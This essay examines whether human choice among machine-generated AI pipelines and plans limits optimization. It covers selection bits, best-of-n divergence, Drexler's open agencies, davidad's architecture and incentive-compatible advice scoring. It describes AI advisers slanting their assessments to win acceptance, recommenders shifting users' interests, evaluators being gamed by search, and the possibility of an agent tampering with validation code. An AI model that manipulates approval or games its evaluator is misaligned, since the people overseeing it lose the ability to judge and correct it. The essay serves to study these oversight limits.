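# Human choice among machine-generated AI pipelines as a limit on optimization

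## Pipelines, candidates and how much one choice can select

An AI pipeline is a set of AI components joined to do one task, plus the settings that control how they work together. Engineers have often tuned pipelines by hand through trial and error, but software can now do much of this work by proposing new versions, running and scoring them, and keeping the best. This raises a safety problem because a process that both generates and selects versions may push a system hard towards something nobody would have asked for. One proposal, found in Eric Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services and in later designs called open agencies, is to have machines generate the candidates and people make the final choice. How much that choice limits the combined system depends partly on how many candidates people choose from.

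### A pipeline that answers customers

A shop might answer its customers' e-mails with a system of four components. A prompt holds the standing instructions. A retriever searches the help pages for passages relevant to the question. A language model writes a reply from the prompt and the passages, and a checker blocks replies that break a rule, for example by promising a refund after the return period. The system also has settings for how many passages the retriever fetches, which model writes the reply, and how strict the checker is.

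Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, describe a compound AI system as a graph. The nodes are operations, such as a model call, a search or a tool, and the edges determine which output goes where. Each node has numerical parameters, such as model weights, and textual ones, such as prompts. Optimizing the system means looking for the version with the highest average score over a set of training queries. The score applies to the final answer, so components don't need scores of their own. This is outer optimization, an automated search over whole pipelines, scored by how well the complete system does. A candidate is one version of a pipeline, model or plan offered for selection.

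Of the 26 methods that Lee and colleagues survey, half keep the pipeline's structure fixed and tune only the contents of its nodes, while the other half can also change the graph. A fixed-structure method would rewrite the shop's prompt; a flexible one might add a second checker or skip the retriever for easy questions. Even with a fixed structure, there are many candidates. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) points out that the number of ways to assign models to stages grows exponentially with the number of stages, so ten models and five stages give 100,000 combinations even if the prompts stay the same. Full runs take a lot of compute, so *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) defines prompt optimization under a fixed budget of evaluation runs. *Optimas* (2025) reduces the need for full runs by learning a local reward for each component that agrees with the global reward.

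The search needs fewer and fewer hand-built components. ReASearch, the system in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), is a single AI agent that decides for itself what to evaluate, what to edit and when to start over. It mostly outperformed specialized optimizers across 14 tasks.

A person can intervene at several points in this process. The shop's manager can set the objective by writing the metric before the search begins, choose from a shortlist of the few candidates left after automatic filtering, or accept or reject a single result. In the last two cases she is the final selector, the person or group whose choice decides which candidate the shop uses. Her approval of a candidate is her judgement of it, as distinct from how good it is, and experiments have shown that the two can diverge under optimization.

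Now suppose the metric is the share of e-mails that end with no refund and no complaint within the week. The search tries a few thousand versions. A prompt that asks for the order number, then a photograph, then the original packaging scores well because many customers give up. A retriever setting that favours pages about exclusions also scores well, as does a checker that lets vague answers through. The search keeps all three changes. The retriever still only ranks passages and the model still only writes replies, and neither has a goal involving refunds, but the pipeline now steers customers away from refunds about as well as if someone had designed it to. A search scored on outcomes can therefore make a whole system behave like an optimizer even though no component is one.

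*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a similar but harmless experiment. A coding agent edited the prompts, feedback, helper code and iteration logic around a second language model, which had frozen weights and wrote programs to play two small games. In one game, ten players share an orchard that bears fruit only while somebody gives up some reward to clean the river. Over twelve runs without human intervention, the agent added an explicit fairness mechanism (usually a cleaning rota) every time the score was the worst-off player's return, and never when it was total output. The agent's instructions did not mention such mechanisms. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, an index of equality was 0.98 under the first score and 0.55 under the second. Changing a score computed outside the frozen model thus produced two quite different systems around it. This isn't a pure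 case, since the second model also does some optimizing of its own by revising its programs over several rounds. Gallego kept the validation code out of the agent's reach so that it couldn't raise its score by tampering with the check.

### Counting selection in bits

Selection pressure is how strongly a process of choosing favours some property. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure it in bits. He takes the probability that a random pick would do at least as well by the chooser's own preferences, then takes the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4, which gives two bits.

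Someone who chooses one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, because the choice has only N possible results. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who runs m analyses, looks at the results and reports one. The mutual information between the choice and the results, which is how much one reveals about the other, is at most log m. It reaches log m when the analyst reports the largest of m results that were all equally likely to be the largest. Choosing can raise the expected score of the reported result above its true average by at most √(2I) standard deviations, where I is the mutual information in natural-log units. This limit is 1.8 standard deviations for the best of 5 and 3.7 for the best of 1,000, so making the list two hundred times as long only about doubles it.

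A related measure is how far selection shifts the whole distribution of results. Best-of-n means drawing n candidates from one source, the generator, and keeping the one that scores highest. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of winners. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this distribution is from the generator's. It is the logarithm of how much likelier selection made each winner, averaged over winners. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this divergence as the amount of optimization done. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the usual formula for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, compared with log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The divergence is lower because the draws are random, and the best of sixteen lands in the generator's top sixteenth only about 64% of the time.

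| Candidates | log₂ n (bits) | Best-of-n shift (nats) | Best-of-n shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

The proof in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, runs roughly as follows. The generator's possible outputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, and each takes up a width equal to its probability. One draw is then a uniformly random point on the line, and the best of n draws is the rightmost of n such points. A single point has density 1 everywhere, while the rightmost of n has density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at position v. The divergence is the average of ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹) over such rightmost points. Since ln v averages −1/n over them, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.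 The argument doesn't depend on who or what ranks the outputs, so it applies to a manager's taste as well as a machine's score.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. An observer sees which output came up but not the exact point within its width, and losing that detail can reduce the divergence but never increase it. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true shift never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however many draws the chooser gets, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. For the shop, a long list of near-copies therefore gives the manager much less choice than its length suggests.

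Divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates in any case. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the score, typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence, and a person spending a minute on each candidate would need 1,000 hours. OpenAI also cautioned that two methods can reach the same divergence with different gains.

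The same scheme applies when the manager looks at candidates one by one and accepts the first that meets her standard. Beirami and colleagues give the shift as the logarithm of one over her acceptance rate. If she accepts one in ten, the shift is 3.3 bits and she has to examine ten candidates on average. If she accepts 99 in 100, the shift is only 0.014 bits.

### A shortlist of five from a thousand

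Suppose the search scores 1,000 candidates and shows the manager the top five. Cutting 1,000 to 5 supplies log₂(1000/5) = 7.6 bits of selection, all from the machine's score. The manager's choice among the five adds at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Russo and Zou give the same formula, log(m/m₀), for the information used by an analyst who ranks m results and picks at random from the top m₀. So a manager who picks at random still gets a pipeline with 7.6 bits of selection for the machine's metric. If she examines the five carefully, she may well find the one that treats customers best, but she can't choose a kinder pipeline ranked 40th. If the search grows to a million candidates and the shortlist stays at five, the machine's part rises to 17.6 bits while hers is still at most 2.3.

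These counts are also upper limits on how much the machine's filtering can select. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who looks for the gene that best predicts weight change. He could have run 6,000 analyses. He picks one pair of time points after seeing the averages, drops half the genes for low expression, and takes the strongest correlation among the remaining 1,000. Russo and Zou expect his early look at the averages to bias the answer less than his last step, because it depends far less on which gene happens to correlate best. Similarly, if the shop's filter had cut the thousand candidates to five by running cost alone, it might have applied no selection to how the pipeline treats customers.

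Some of the machine's bits may also select for things other than what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a score learned from M pairwise comparisons, in which a judge says which of two responses is better. They prove that the gain in true preference grows at most with the square root of either the divergence from the starting system or roughly the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. In their model, 100 comparisons support at most 7.65 bits' worth of gain, however many candidates a search ranks with the score. This happens to be almost exactly the number of bits used by the cut from 1,000 to 5. Their experiments fit the law closely but used a large reward model in place of human judges, so it is less certain how well the law describes people.

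### Fifty rounds of eight

All of this assumes a fixed generator. The best-of-n formula measures distance from the generator as it was when the draws began, but many searches change the generator as they go. Gallego's agent, for instance, built every new proposal on the best version so far.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained language models to imitate their own best-of-N outputs. They observe that taking the best of N from a generator that already produces best-of-N results is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. After M rounds, it is the best of N to the power M. Suppose the manager picks one of eight candidates every week, and the search retrains its generator each time to produce what she would have picked. Each pick supplies at most three bits, but that limit applies to each round, not to the total. After fifty weeks, she has looked at 400 candidates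 and supplied up to 150 bits. To select as strongly in one sitting, she would need a list of 8⁵⁰ = 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, candidates.

In practice the total would be lower, perhaps much lower. The generator has to reproduce her choices faithfully, there have to be better candidates left to find, and her taste has to stay the same from week to week. If she changes her mind in March about what a good reply looks like, some of February's bits were wasted. But a generator can learn more than last week's winner. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that keep the best-of-N step and train the generator to produce candidates for it, so that the generator learns to mix its strongest outputs with more varied ones. The manager's eight candidates would then already be optimized for being picked.

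### What the choice might limit

The claim that human choice limits such a system could be about how hard the system is optimized, what it is optimized for, or which results people use.

How strongly a pipeline optimizes depends on the number of candidates, the number of rounds and whether the generator learns between them. A manager who chooses only at the end has no influence over the 7.6 bits of selection that came before her shortlist. If every round must wait for her, she does have influence, and her reviewer throughput, the number of candidates she can examine properly in a given time, sets the pace. If the search continues without waiting and she can only steer or interrupt it, she is a human on the loop, and the machine sets the pace.

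Whoever writes the metric mostly decides what the system is optimized for. Gallego changed one line of the objective and got a different kind of pipeline. Choosing from a shortlist can also shift the aim towards whatever wins approval, a little in one round and possibly a great deal over fifty. A critic, meaning an AI system that looks for faults in candidates and reports them to the person choosing, might make approval depend more on quality, but it adds no options to the list.

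The number of bits in a choice is a poor guide to its practical effect. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads. By the paper's measure, the AI exerts about one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure. Similarly, the final selector's "no" to a single pipeline carries at most one bit, but it can still keep a harmful system away from every customer. This works only if she might actually say no. Rubber-stamping, which is approving by habit without an examination that could have led to rejection, keeps the procedure but removes the veto. The veto also applies only to pipelines that are held back until she decides. If the shop scores its thousand candidates on real e-mails, all thousand will have answered customers before the shortlist reaches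 her.

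## Drexler's 2019 report: machines propose options and people choose

Drexler's proposal that machines generate options and people choose among them is part of a wider argument about what advanced AI might look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals in the world. It could instead be a large collection of services, each built for a task such as translation, circuit design or building new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. He expects people to keep making the most important decisions themselves, because he sees little to gain from handing them over.

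His reason is that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its intelligence without giving up the decision. The system draws up several proposals with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and a person picks one. It doesn't need a formula for trading costs against benefits. It can use the Pareto criterion to drop any option that another option matches on every count and beats on at least one, and leave the person to weigh the rest. In the earlier example, the shop's manager might be offered a cheap pipeline, a fast one and one that passes more customers to a human. She wouldn't have to decide beforehand how much money a happier customer is worth. She would have more to decide than if a search had used a single score, but the proposals still wouldn't show a property that nobody thought to list, such as how many customers give up.

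Drexler outlines a system for engineering design. A conversational interface takes in what people want, and another component turns it into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates designs, simulates them, and scores them against objectives and constraints. Designs that pass AI-supported screening and comparison with rivals may go into use, and experience with them informs the next round. This process is outer optimization, though Drexler doesn't call it that. He notes that no component has the task of improving itself or of optimizing the world at large, and he expects selection for efficiency to remove activity that doesn't serve the task. That may well help against components with aims unrelated to the task. It would not have stopped the pipeline that wore customers out, because each of those changes served the metric.

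### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Competition might push people out of AI research and development to save time, making it less safe. Drexler responds by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the development loop, which may then have to wait for people. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by checking how well new components perform in applications and using the results to adjust training or budgets. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of delivered components, among other things, so that people can step in. Guidance and monitoring need not slow the loop down.

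For basic AI research, which covers algorithms, architectures, training methods and development tools, Drexler puts people on the loop rather than in it. He thinks this need not sacrifice safety because a better training method has no direct effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it. He writes that many applications, however, will call for extensive human involvement, and that human guidance is typically essential to their value and safety.

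Pipeline tuning falls on both sides of this line. The shop's pipeline is an application, since its replies go to customers. The software that tunes it is closer to basic technology, because the same optimizer could also work on a translation service or a better optimizer. Application tuning now runs the way Drexler imagined basic research would, with thousands of candidates, automatic scores and no pauses. Gallego's coding agent completed its runs without human intervention, which did no harm because the programs only played two small games. Much the same loop, applied to customers' e-mails, would be developing an application.

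Whether Drexler's scheme fits depends more on where the candidates run while the search scores them than on the kind of software. A company that tests candidates on stored e-mails can leave the manager out of the search loop and bring her in before release, which fits the scheme quite well. But if it tests them on live customers, the candidates affect those customers before she is involved.

### Advice and its acceptance

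Letting people choose among options limits very little if the system that proposes the options can steer the choice. This is an old worry about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world through whoever acts on its answers, although some people have thought oracles safer than agents. Drexler discusses this problem in section 25 of his report and does not claim that the argument is new.

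If developers score an advisory system by the results that follow its advice, the score depends partly on whether the client takes the advice. Anything that makes the client more likely to take it can therefore raise the score. Drexler expects such a system, at a minimum, to distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks. He proposes instead to score the advice by the results expected if the client takes it.

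Let V be the value of the outcome, a the event that the client takes the advice, and P(a) its probability. The expected value is P(a) × E[V given a] + (1 − P(a)) × E[V given not a]. A system scored on this sum can gain by raising P(a) whenever the expected value is higher if the client takes the advice than if the client refuses it. Drexler's score uses only E[V given a], the expected value given that the client takes the advice. This does not depend on P(a), so the system gains nothing by making the client more likely to accept.

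Suppose the shop's adviser can recommend pipeline A, which would save 60 staff hours a month, or pipeline B, which would save 50. If the manager refuses, the saving is zero. Pipeline A requires the staff to learn a new screen, and the manager accepts it half the time when the adviser mentions the screen and nearly always when it doesn't. It is easier to persuade her to accept pipeline B.

| Recommendation | Chance she accepts | Score on results | Score on results given acceptance |
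|---|---|---|---|
| A, described plainly | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| A, with a slant | 95% | 57 | 60 |
| B, described plainly | 90% | 45 | 50 |
| B, with a slant | 99% | 49.5 | 50 |

Recommending A with a slant earns the highest score on results. If the developers found a way to forbid slanting, recommending B would score highest, because B is more acceptable, though worse for the shop. Drexler's score is higher for A, and slanting neither raises nor lowers it. He claims only that the advice will be neutral in this respect, so some other check has to favour the plain description.

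How developers estimate the score also matters. Suppose pipeline A saves 80 hours in quiet months and 40 in busy ones, half the months are quiet, and the manager can tell which kind is coming. If she always accepts, the average saving is 60 hours. If a gloomy description makes her accept only before quiet months, the average over accepted cases rises to 80, so the adviser still gains by steering her. The score has to reflect what would happen if she took the advice regardless of her reasons, which a simple average over past acceptances doesn't show.

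The argument also does not show that the options are good. Drexler notes that avoiding options that meet the stated objective perversely depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. The pipeline that exhausts customers could save many staff hours if people accepted it.

### Only one option gets a result

Drexler's adviser also has to project the costs, benefits and risks of every option it proposes. To reward accurate projections, someone has to compare them with what happened, but only the chosen option produces an outcome.

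*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a project manager choosing between two developers, A and B. Experts forecast each developer's chance of finishing on time and earn a reward for improving on the current forecast, but only forecasts about the developer the manager hires count. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because she didn't improve B's forecast. If she instead reports 70% for A and lowers B's forecast below that, the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast. The scoring alone gives her a reason to mislead the manager, since she has no personal interest in who gets the job.

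Rewarding an expert for accurate forecasts can also favour actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example in which a client uses an expert's forecasts to choose between two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a quarter of the time. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the expert forecasts honestly, the client takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20% chance of success, the client takes the worse one and the expected score rises to −0.56, because an action that usually fails is easier to forecast than one that succeeds half the time.

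Chen and colleagues address this by having the manager sometimes choose at random and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If she had a one in a hundred chance of choosing an option, its score is multiplied by 100, and the experts no longer gain by influencing her. But they prove that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of selection, and that the manager's worst-case payments grow without limit as that chance approaches zero. This is a serious drawback where some options may be harmful, because any pipeline on the list, even one the manager would veto, would sometimes reach customers.

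Hudson avoids the lottery by using two or more advisers. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so none of them gains an advantage from a more predictable option. In equilibrium, the client can learn which action she prefers and take it every time. The main proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment, so the results are stronger evidence that the incentive to favor such options can be removed than that it would be removed in practice.

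Another route is to ask for a recommendation and always follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that a share in the proceeds then gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. Because the client always accepts, the expert has no acceptance decision to manipulate. However, a payment that keeps the recommendation honest can strictly reward honesty about little beyond the action's expected value. It can't strictly reward an honest estimate of the chance of a particular disaster, which is the kind of information Drexler wants included with the options. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* also uses a single expert's recommendation to avoid random choice. This solution is awkward for human control because the client always follows the expert's choice.

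### Which advisers stay in use

Even a perfect way of scoring advice would not determine which advisers people keep. Suppose the shop in the earlier example can choose from equal numbers of plain and slanting advisers, all of which recommend pipeline A and get Drexler's score of 60. Suppose also that businesses copy each adviser in proportion to how often clients accept its advice. In every round, clients accept advice from the slanting advisers 95 times for every 50 times they accept it from the plain ones. The slanting advisers make up 66% of the population after one round and 96% after five. The population shifts towards advisers that win acceptance even though nobody has trained any of them to do so.

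Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced an effect of this kind in toy experiments, reported in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one experiment, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating earns a whole point more on the next turn. Learners trained only on immediate reward almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. They gave up immediate reward to improve their future circumstances, although the inner training still counted only immediate reward.

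Cooperation was harmless here, but Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, where a system improves its future circumstances by changing its readers. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. It caused extra drift only in recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the opportunity. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender. The environments were built to include an incentive for this kind of influence, so the results don't show how strong that incentive would be for commercial advisers. They do show that a harmless training objective doesn't guarantee harmless behavior when another process determines which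 systems survive.

Drexler concedes that if developers compete and demand for their systems' outputs measures success, the incentives are perverse, and advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful. He expects competition to favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices unless something effective counteracts this. He also says that "effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because people can get what they think they want and be worse off, as with foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

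Drexler's countermeasures include AI systems that criticize and monitor other systems' plans, an idea he developed further in his later work on open agencies. He also proposes learned models of human approval and disapproval, which could remove options that people would predictably reject. He acknowledges that such a model can judge only the consequences that somebody has predicted. The model also adds a round of automatic selection for predicted approval before the manager sees the list, which could worsen the original problem if the options people approve of are not the best ones.

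Della Penna's theoretical paper *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) can be used to work out how much pressure towards acceptance an honest scoring scheme could withstand. It starts from the principle that advice may influence the decision but must not influence the standard by which the adviser is later judged. Della Penna proves that honest reporting remains the best policy if m > D + 2Lε. Here m is the least expected payment an adviser loses by reporting dishonestly under an untainted evaluation, and D is the most it could gain from swaying the decision itself, as when a vendor wants the contract. The leak, ε, is how far the actual evaluation can depart from an untainted one, measured as a change in probability, and L is how strongly payment depends on the evaluation.

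Suppose payments range over 10 points (L = 10), honesty is worth 3 points, winning is worth 2 and the leak is 10%. The condition fails, because 3 is less than 2 for winning plus 2 for the leak. Tripling all the payments satisfies it, since 9 is more than 2 + 6. With a leak of 20%, no increase is enough, because the leak term grows faster than the reward for honesty. Larger payments can therefore outweigh an adviser's interest in being accepted, but not its influence over the client's later verdict on the advice. The leak could be large for a manager who judges a pipeline mainly by its vendor's own reports. The theorem assumes advisers that respond to payment, and Della Penna leaves estimating these quantities in real systems to later work.

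### The cost of waiting for a person

When the blog Slate Star Codex reviewed the report, early readers countered with an essay by the writer Gwern. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems which only advise, and leave people to approve and carry out every action, will lose to systems that act for themselves. Speed is part of the reason. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the decision more than twice as fast, and a competitor without an overseer has no such limit.

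Gwern also argues that systems able to act learn better, because they can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run. This argument is weaker when the manager only chooses among the finished pipelines, because the automated search already chooses its own experiments.

The Slate Star Codex reviewer also predicted pressure to build agents, since plans that people have to carry out themselves would be less effective, and wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions partly explains why. He accepts that speed will favour AI control of tactical actions such as missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he argues that strategic decisions involve higher stakes, less urgency and less definite criteria, so people have both the time and a good reason to consider alternatives. A strategy can also include fast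 responses planned in advance. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy allows for swift counterstrikes.

Amdahl's law supports this reply when decisions are rare. If a search runs for ten days and then waits one day for the manager, removing her would cut eleven days to ten, which is hardly worth the risk. But if there are fifty rounds, each with an hour of machine time and a day's wait for her answer, removing her would cut the total from 52 days to about two. Fifty rounds also gave her choices the most potential influence, up to 150 bits in the earlier example, compared with 2.3 bits for a single pick from five. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where their choices could most affect the result.

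Chess gives some idea of how the human role in choosing from a menu changes as machines improve. By Gwern's account, when grandmasters first teamed up with programs in "advanced chess", they chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the humans came to pick among several moves the program suggested, and they still added a good deal. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and people now mainly prepare openings beforehand. This fits Drexler's distinction fairly well, because machines took over the fast choices while people kept the slow preparation. But chess has an undisputed winner, so everyone could see when human choices had begun to lose games. A manager choosing between a cheaper pipeline and a kinder one has no such clear measure of success. Her employer therefore has less reason to replace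 her, but is also less likely to notice if she has stopped adding anything.

Drexler's answer for emergencies is weaker. When time is short, he writes, the person in charge could glance down a list of "presumably excellent options" and pick one by instinct. A person still makes the decision, but the safety of the result then depends almost entirely on the search and the filter that produced the list. Gwern expects people to check an AI system's answers less as they come to trust it, and later evidence on habitual approval is relevant to whether they do. Drexler predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them. They could both be right, since executives could keep the final choice while examining less and less of what they choose.

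## Open agencies: proposals, AI critics and a human decision

Drexler's 2019 report treated AI critics as one safeguard among several. In 2023 he gave them a permanent role in what he called an open agency, which divides work among separate roles, as an organization does. He contrasted this with a single agent that makes plans nobody else can read and carries them out itself. He had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepted that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

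People write the goal as a prompt, and generative models produce many different plans. Critics compare the plans and look for problems, and the agency chooses one. Other AI agents then carry it out in small steps, each with its own task, schedule and budget. Monitoring systems track the results so that the plan can change.

Suppose the shop's manager wants faster replies without more complaints. One generator proposes switching to a faster language model, another proposes rewriting the help pages, and a third proposes sending refund disputes straight to staff. One critic estimates costs, one checks consumer law, and one looks for ways the proposals could harm customers. If the manager chooses the help pages, an agent gets a week to rewrite the twelve most visited ones. It may rewrite them badly, but it has no authority to change the refund rules.

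The 2023 text doesn't specify who selects the plans. Drexler writes that they are selected "with the aid of" comparison and evaluation mechanisms, which could describe a board reading the critics' reports or a program that takes the plan with the highest average rating. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) is more definite, describing the choice among plans as "a task for humans advised by AI systems", which identify problems and clarify trade-offs. Drexler thinks this would work even with superintelligent systems in every role. His model is human institutions, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole.

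Drexler also points out that one very capable model could fill the separate roles, writing the plans, criticizing them and carrying them out in separate sessions. This makes an open agency cheap to build, but critics that are copies of the planner may well miss what the planner missed.

Plans in an open agency have to be written down so that other components can act on them, and Drexler suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This should help people understand what they are approving, but it also selects for good explanations, which bad plans can have too.

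Picking a plan gives people only limited influence over its contents. Even choosing among four billion plans supplies only about 32 bits of information, while a four-kilobyte plan can hold almost 33,000, so nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from its generator. Comments can add more information, and may be a more important human contribution than the final pick. If the manager writes that customers should only need to send a photograph when an item arrives damaged, she adds a rule that perhaps none of the plans contained. Drexler's model allows for this, since evaluation also guides revision.

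### Davidad's formal version

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, borrowed Drexler's term for a much more mathematical design. The 2022 draft by davidad, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separates learning about the world, planning and acting. It has roughly six steps:

1. People agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. AI systems build a formal model of the world from scientific data, and people review it.
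3. Other AI systems help people express what they want in the model's language.
4. A training process searches for policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, and a checker tries to prove limits on how badly each policy could turn out.
5. A program called a bargaining solver works out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one.
6. The stakeholders read reports on that policy, and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it.

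The proofs in step 4 are only as good as the model of the world, so davidad wants the model to contain a set of probability distributions instead of a single best guess. The checker has to verify that each proof holds under the worst distribution in the set. The guarantee then holds if the true distribution is anywhere in the set, even if nobody knows which one it is.

The solver in step 5 selects a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would serve one stakeholder better without serving another worse. Drexler's 2019 report left the choice among Pareto-optimal options to a person, but davidad's solver makes it automatically.

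The AI Objectives Institute's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* (2023) describes one way to do this. A program lists the Pareto-optimal options and then looks for the one with the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of the stakeholders' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In davidad's two-party code, without an agreement, a lottery would pick one party to decide alone as a "random dictator". Suppose the shop's owner and staff rate four policies.

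| Policy | Value to owner | Value to staff |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 8 |
| S | 5 | 5 |

S drops out because Q is better for both sides. In the lottery, the owner would choose P and the staff would choose R, so each side would get 5 on average. Q gives each side 1 more than the lottery, while P and R each leave one side worse off. The solver therefore selects Q, and the owner and staff only have to say whether to go ahead.

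That final answer supplies at most one bit, compared with 1.6 bits if they had chosen among P, Q and R themselves. Most of the human influence comes earlier. The numbers in the table depend on what the owner and staff said they wanted, and the table leaves out the customers because nobody included them when setting the agenda. At the end, the only way to correct that is to refuse Q and start again.

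The earlier steps would demand a great deal of human attention. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, expect people to verify the world model line by line. They also say that the plan needs AI close to human level to build the model, and that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Davidad cites Google's codebase as a precedent for the reviewing, and says at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines. This shows that an organization can review a huge amount of text over many years, but it is weaker evidence that people could review a formal model of the world in the time available.

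### Where the programme stands in 2026

In March 2024 davidad added a note calling the draft largely outdated. His thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had replaced it. He stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture.

The programme has since narrowed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) published an interview about its decision to abandon the selection for the programme's second technical area, which was to cover machine learning. The first area expanded from a focus on control systems for physical equipment to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, including checks on software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that let many AI agents quickly produce large amounts of formally verified work. ARIA's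 *Safeguarded AI* page says that the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity and that davidad has become a technical advisor. The programme is still running, and ARIA opened a round of applications on 4 September 2026 and plans to notify applicants on 30 November.

Formal proofs about software are much narrower than bargaining over policies for the whole world, but they still matter for human choice. A reviewer can check the statement that the software has been proved to satisfy instead of reading all the code. For the shop, a proof might show that the checker never lets through a promise of a late refund. The manager could rely on that without testing thousands of replies, but she would still have to notice that the statement leaves out customers who give up.

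### A few careful judgements

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025) that many AI systems compete to do most of the work under simple rules, while a small number of carefully considered human judgements determines which of them to follow. One example is a scheme for sharing money among open-source projects that depend on one another. AI models estimate how much credit each project deserves. A human jury considers a random sample of comparisons between projects, and the models that agree best with the jury determine the rest.

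This way, people choose the judge, and the judge decides the individual cases. People can spend an hour on a question they would otherwise have to answer in seconds, and if the sample of questions they check is random and secret, a model can't do well by preparing only for those questions.

But the more models compete, the more questions the jury must answer to tell a good model from a lucky one. Suppose the jury answers 100 yes-or-no questions and 1,000 models enter, all guessing at random. On average a model agrees with the jury on 50 answers, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of the 1,000 will agree on about 66. With only a handful of entrants, 66 would be fairly good evidence of skill. The winning model will also learn the jury's consistent mistakes, because it is selected for agreeing with the jury.

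### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

The main objection to all these designs is that searching for the plan an evaluator rates highest also selects for plans the evaluator overrates, whether the evaluator is a person, an AI critic or a committee of both.

The problem is fairly mild in a simple model. Suppose a plan's rating is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error's standard deviation is half that of quality. Picking the best-rated of five plans gains 1.04 standard deviations of quality on average, and the winner's rating is 0.26 too high. With 1,000 plans, the gain is 2.90 and the rating is 0.72 too high. More search produces better plans here, although people will expect too much of them.

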